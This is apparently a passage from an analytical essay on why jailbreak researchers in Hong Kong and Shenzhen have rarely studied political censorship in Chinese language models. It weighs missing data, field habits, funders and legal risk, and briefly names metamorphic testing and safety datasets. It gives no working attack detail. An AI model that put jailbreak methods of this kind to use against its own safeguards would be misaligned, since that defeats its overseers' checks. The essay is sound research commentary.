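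The main jailbreak groups in Hong Kong and Shenzhen do not seem to have published a study of political censorship in Chinese models, though a full search of their papers might find one. They have the skills to do one. Swapping the two sides of a statement is a form of metamorphic testing, which Lyu's group at CUHK had already applied to content filters. The study could also be small, since 646 prompts is less than a third of the number the cipher study used to test a single code.

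### Possible reasons for the gap

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. The table shows what each would lead an outsider to expect.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The groups add political tests once suitable questions exist | Fits the two 2023 papers |
| Habits of the field | Jailbreak groups elsewhere leave politics out about as often | Fits, though nobody seems to have counted |
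| Funders' priorities | Groups study politics less when they depend on public grants or Chinese companies | Little either way |
| Legal risk | Groups study foreign politics but avoid China's, more so since 2020 | One HKUST study fits, HKGAI's test does not |

Missing data has become a weaker explanation over time. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* includes region-specific risks, which were the most common type of risk in the five models tested. The dataset has 3,042 questions in Chinese, according to MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that built it. Peking University's Beaver-zh-hk also covers Hong Kong politics. Researchers who want political questions could now use either, although both were designed mainly to find unsafe answers rather than censorship.

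The habits of the field probably explain much of the lack of research on political censorship. The MBZUAI team added regional topics when it adapted an English dataset, because the original did not cover them. The first version of Meta's LlamaGuard had six categories of harm, none of them political, though a later version added false information about elections. Jailbreak researchers usually test whether models will help with crimes, not whether their answers are politically slanted. Wei and colleagues at Berkeley did not study political censorship either, for reasons unrelated to Hong Kong's laws.

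There is less evidence about funders. XSafety acknowledges a grant from the RGC's General Research Fund. The Tsinghua team acknowledges NSFC grants and still wrote 947 political prompts, though the funding may have affected the prompts' release. Companies are another possible source of pressure. Tencent employees co-wrote both the cipher study and XSafety, and a company that must follow Chinese content rules has reasons to avoid publishing on censorship. None of this shows that a funder or employer intervened.

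Legal risk is the hardest to assess. Mainland rules on generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but exempt research that does not offer a service to the public, so there is no obvious formal ban on testing. A test would still involve writing and publishing questions about subjects such as Taiwanese or Hong Kong independence, along with the model's replies. A cautious researcher might avoid this without asking a lawyer. HKGAI's published test suggests that some researchers can do this work, but staff at a government-funded centre may feel safer doing it than a doctoral student would.

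Comparing similar researchers would help separate these explanations. If jailbreak groups in Singapore and the United States test Chinese models for political censorship no more often than those in Hong Kong, the habits of the field would be enough to explain the pattern. If Hong Kong groups do so much less often, the next step would be to check whether academics who moved abroad changed their research topics. Wenxuan Wang's move to Renmin University in Beijing allows a comparison in the other direction, but one person's choices are weak evidence.

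Records of abandoned work would be better evidence still. Rejected grant applications, ethics reviews and comments from company lawyers could show institutional pressure, and confidential interviews could reveal projects that researchers considered but never proposed. The Tsinghua team could settle the narrower question about the benchmark by explaining why it postponed releasing the political prompts.
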